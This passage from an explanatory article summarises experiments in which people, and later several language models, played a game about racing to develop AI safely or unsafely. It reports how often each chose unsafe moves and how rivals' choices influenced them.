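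The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who fell behind also tended to make more unsafe choices, though the evidence for this was weaker.

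If labs behave like the players, a lab that skips its tests could lead others to skip theirs. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt every lab, so the experiment can't show whether a shared danger would make people more careful. The players also had no pool to contribute to.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to language models. Each round was worth between 0.6 and 2.4 points, and the prize was worth 100. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven models compared ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people also varied much more than repeated runs of a single model did. People used all eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers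 found, while both Claude models almost always followed one of two.

Some of the models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs 17% of the time. They did not report the same full test for the seven models in the comparison, and they describe their findings as exploratory.
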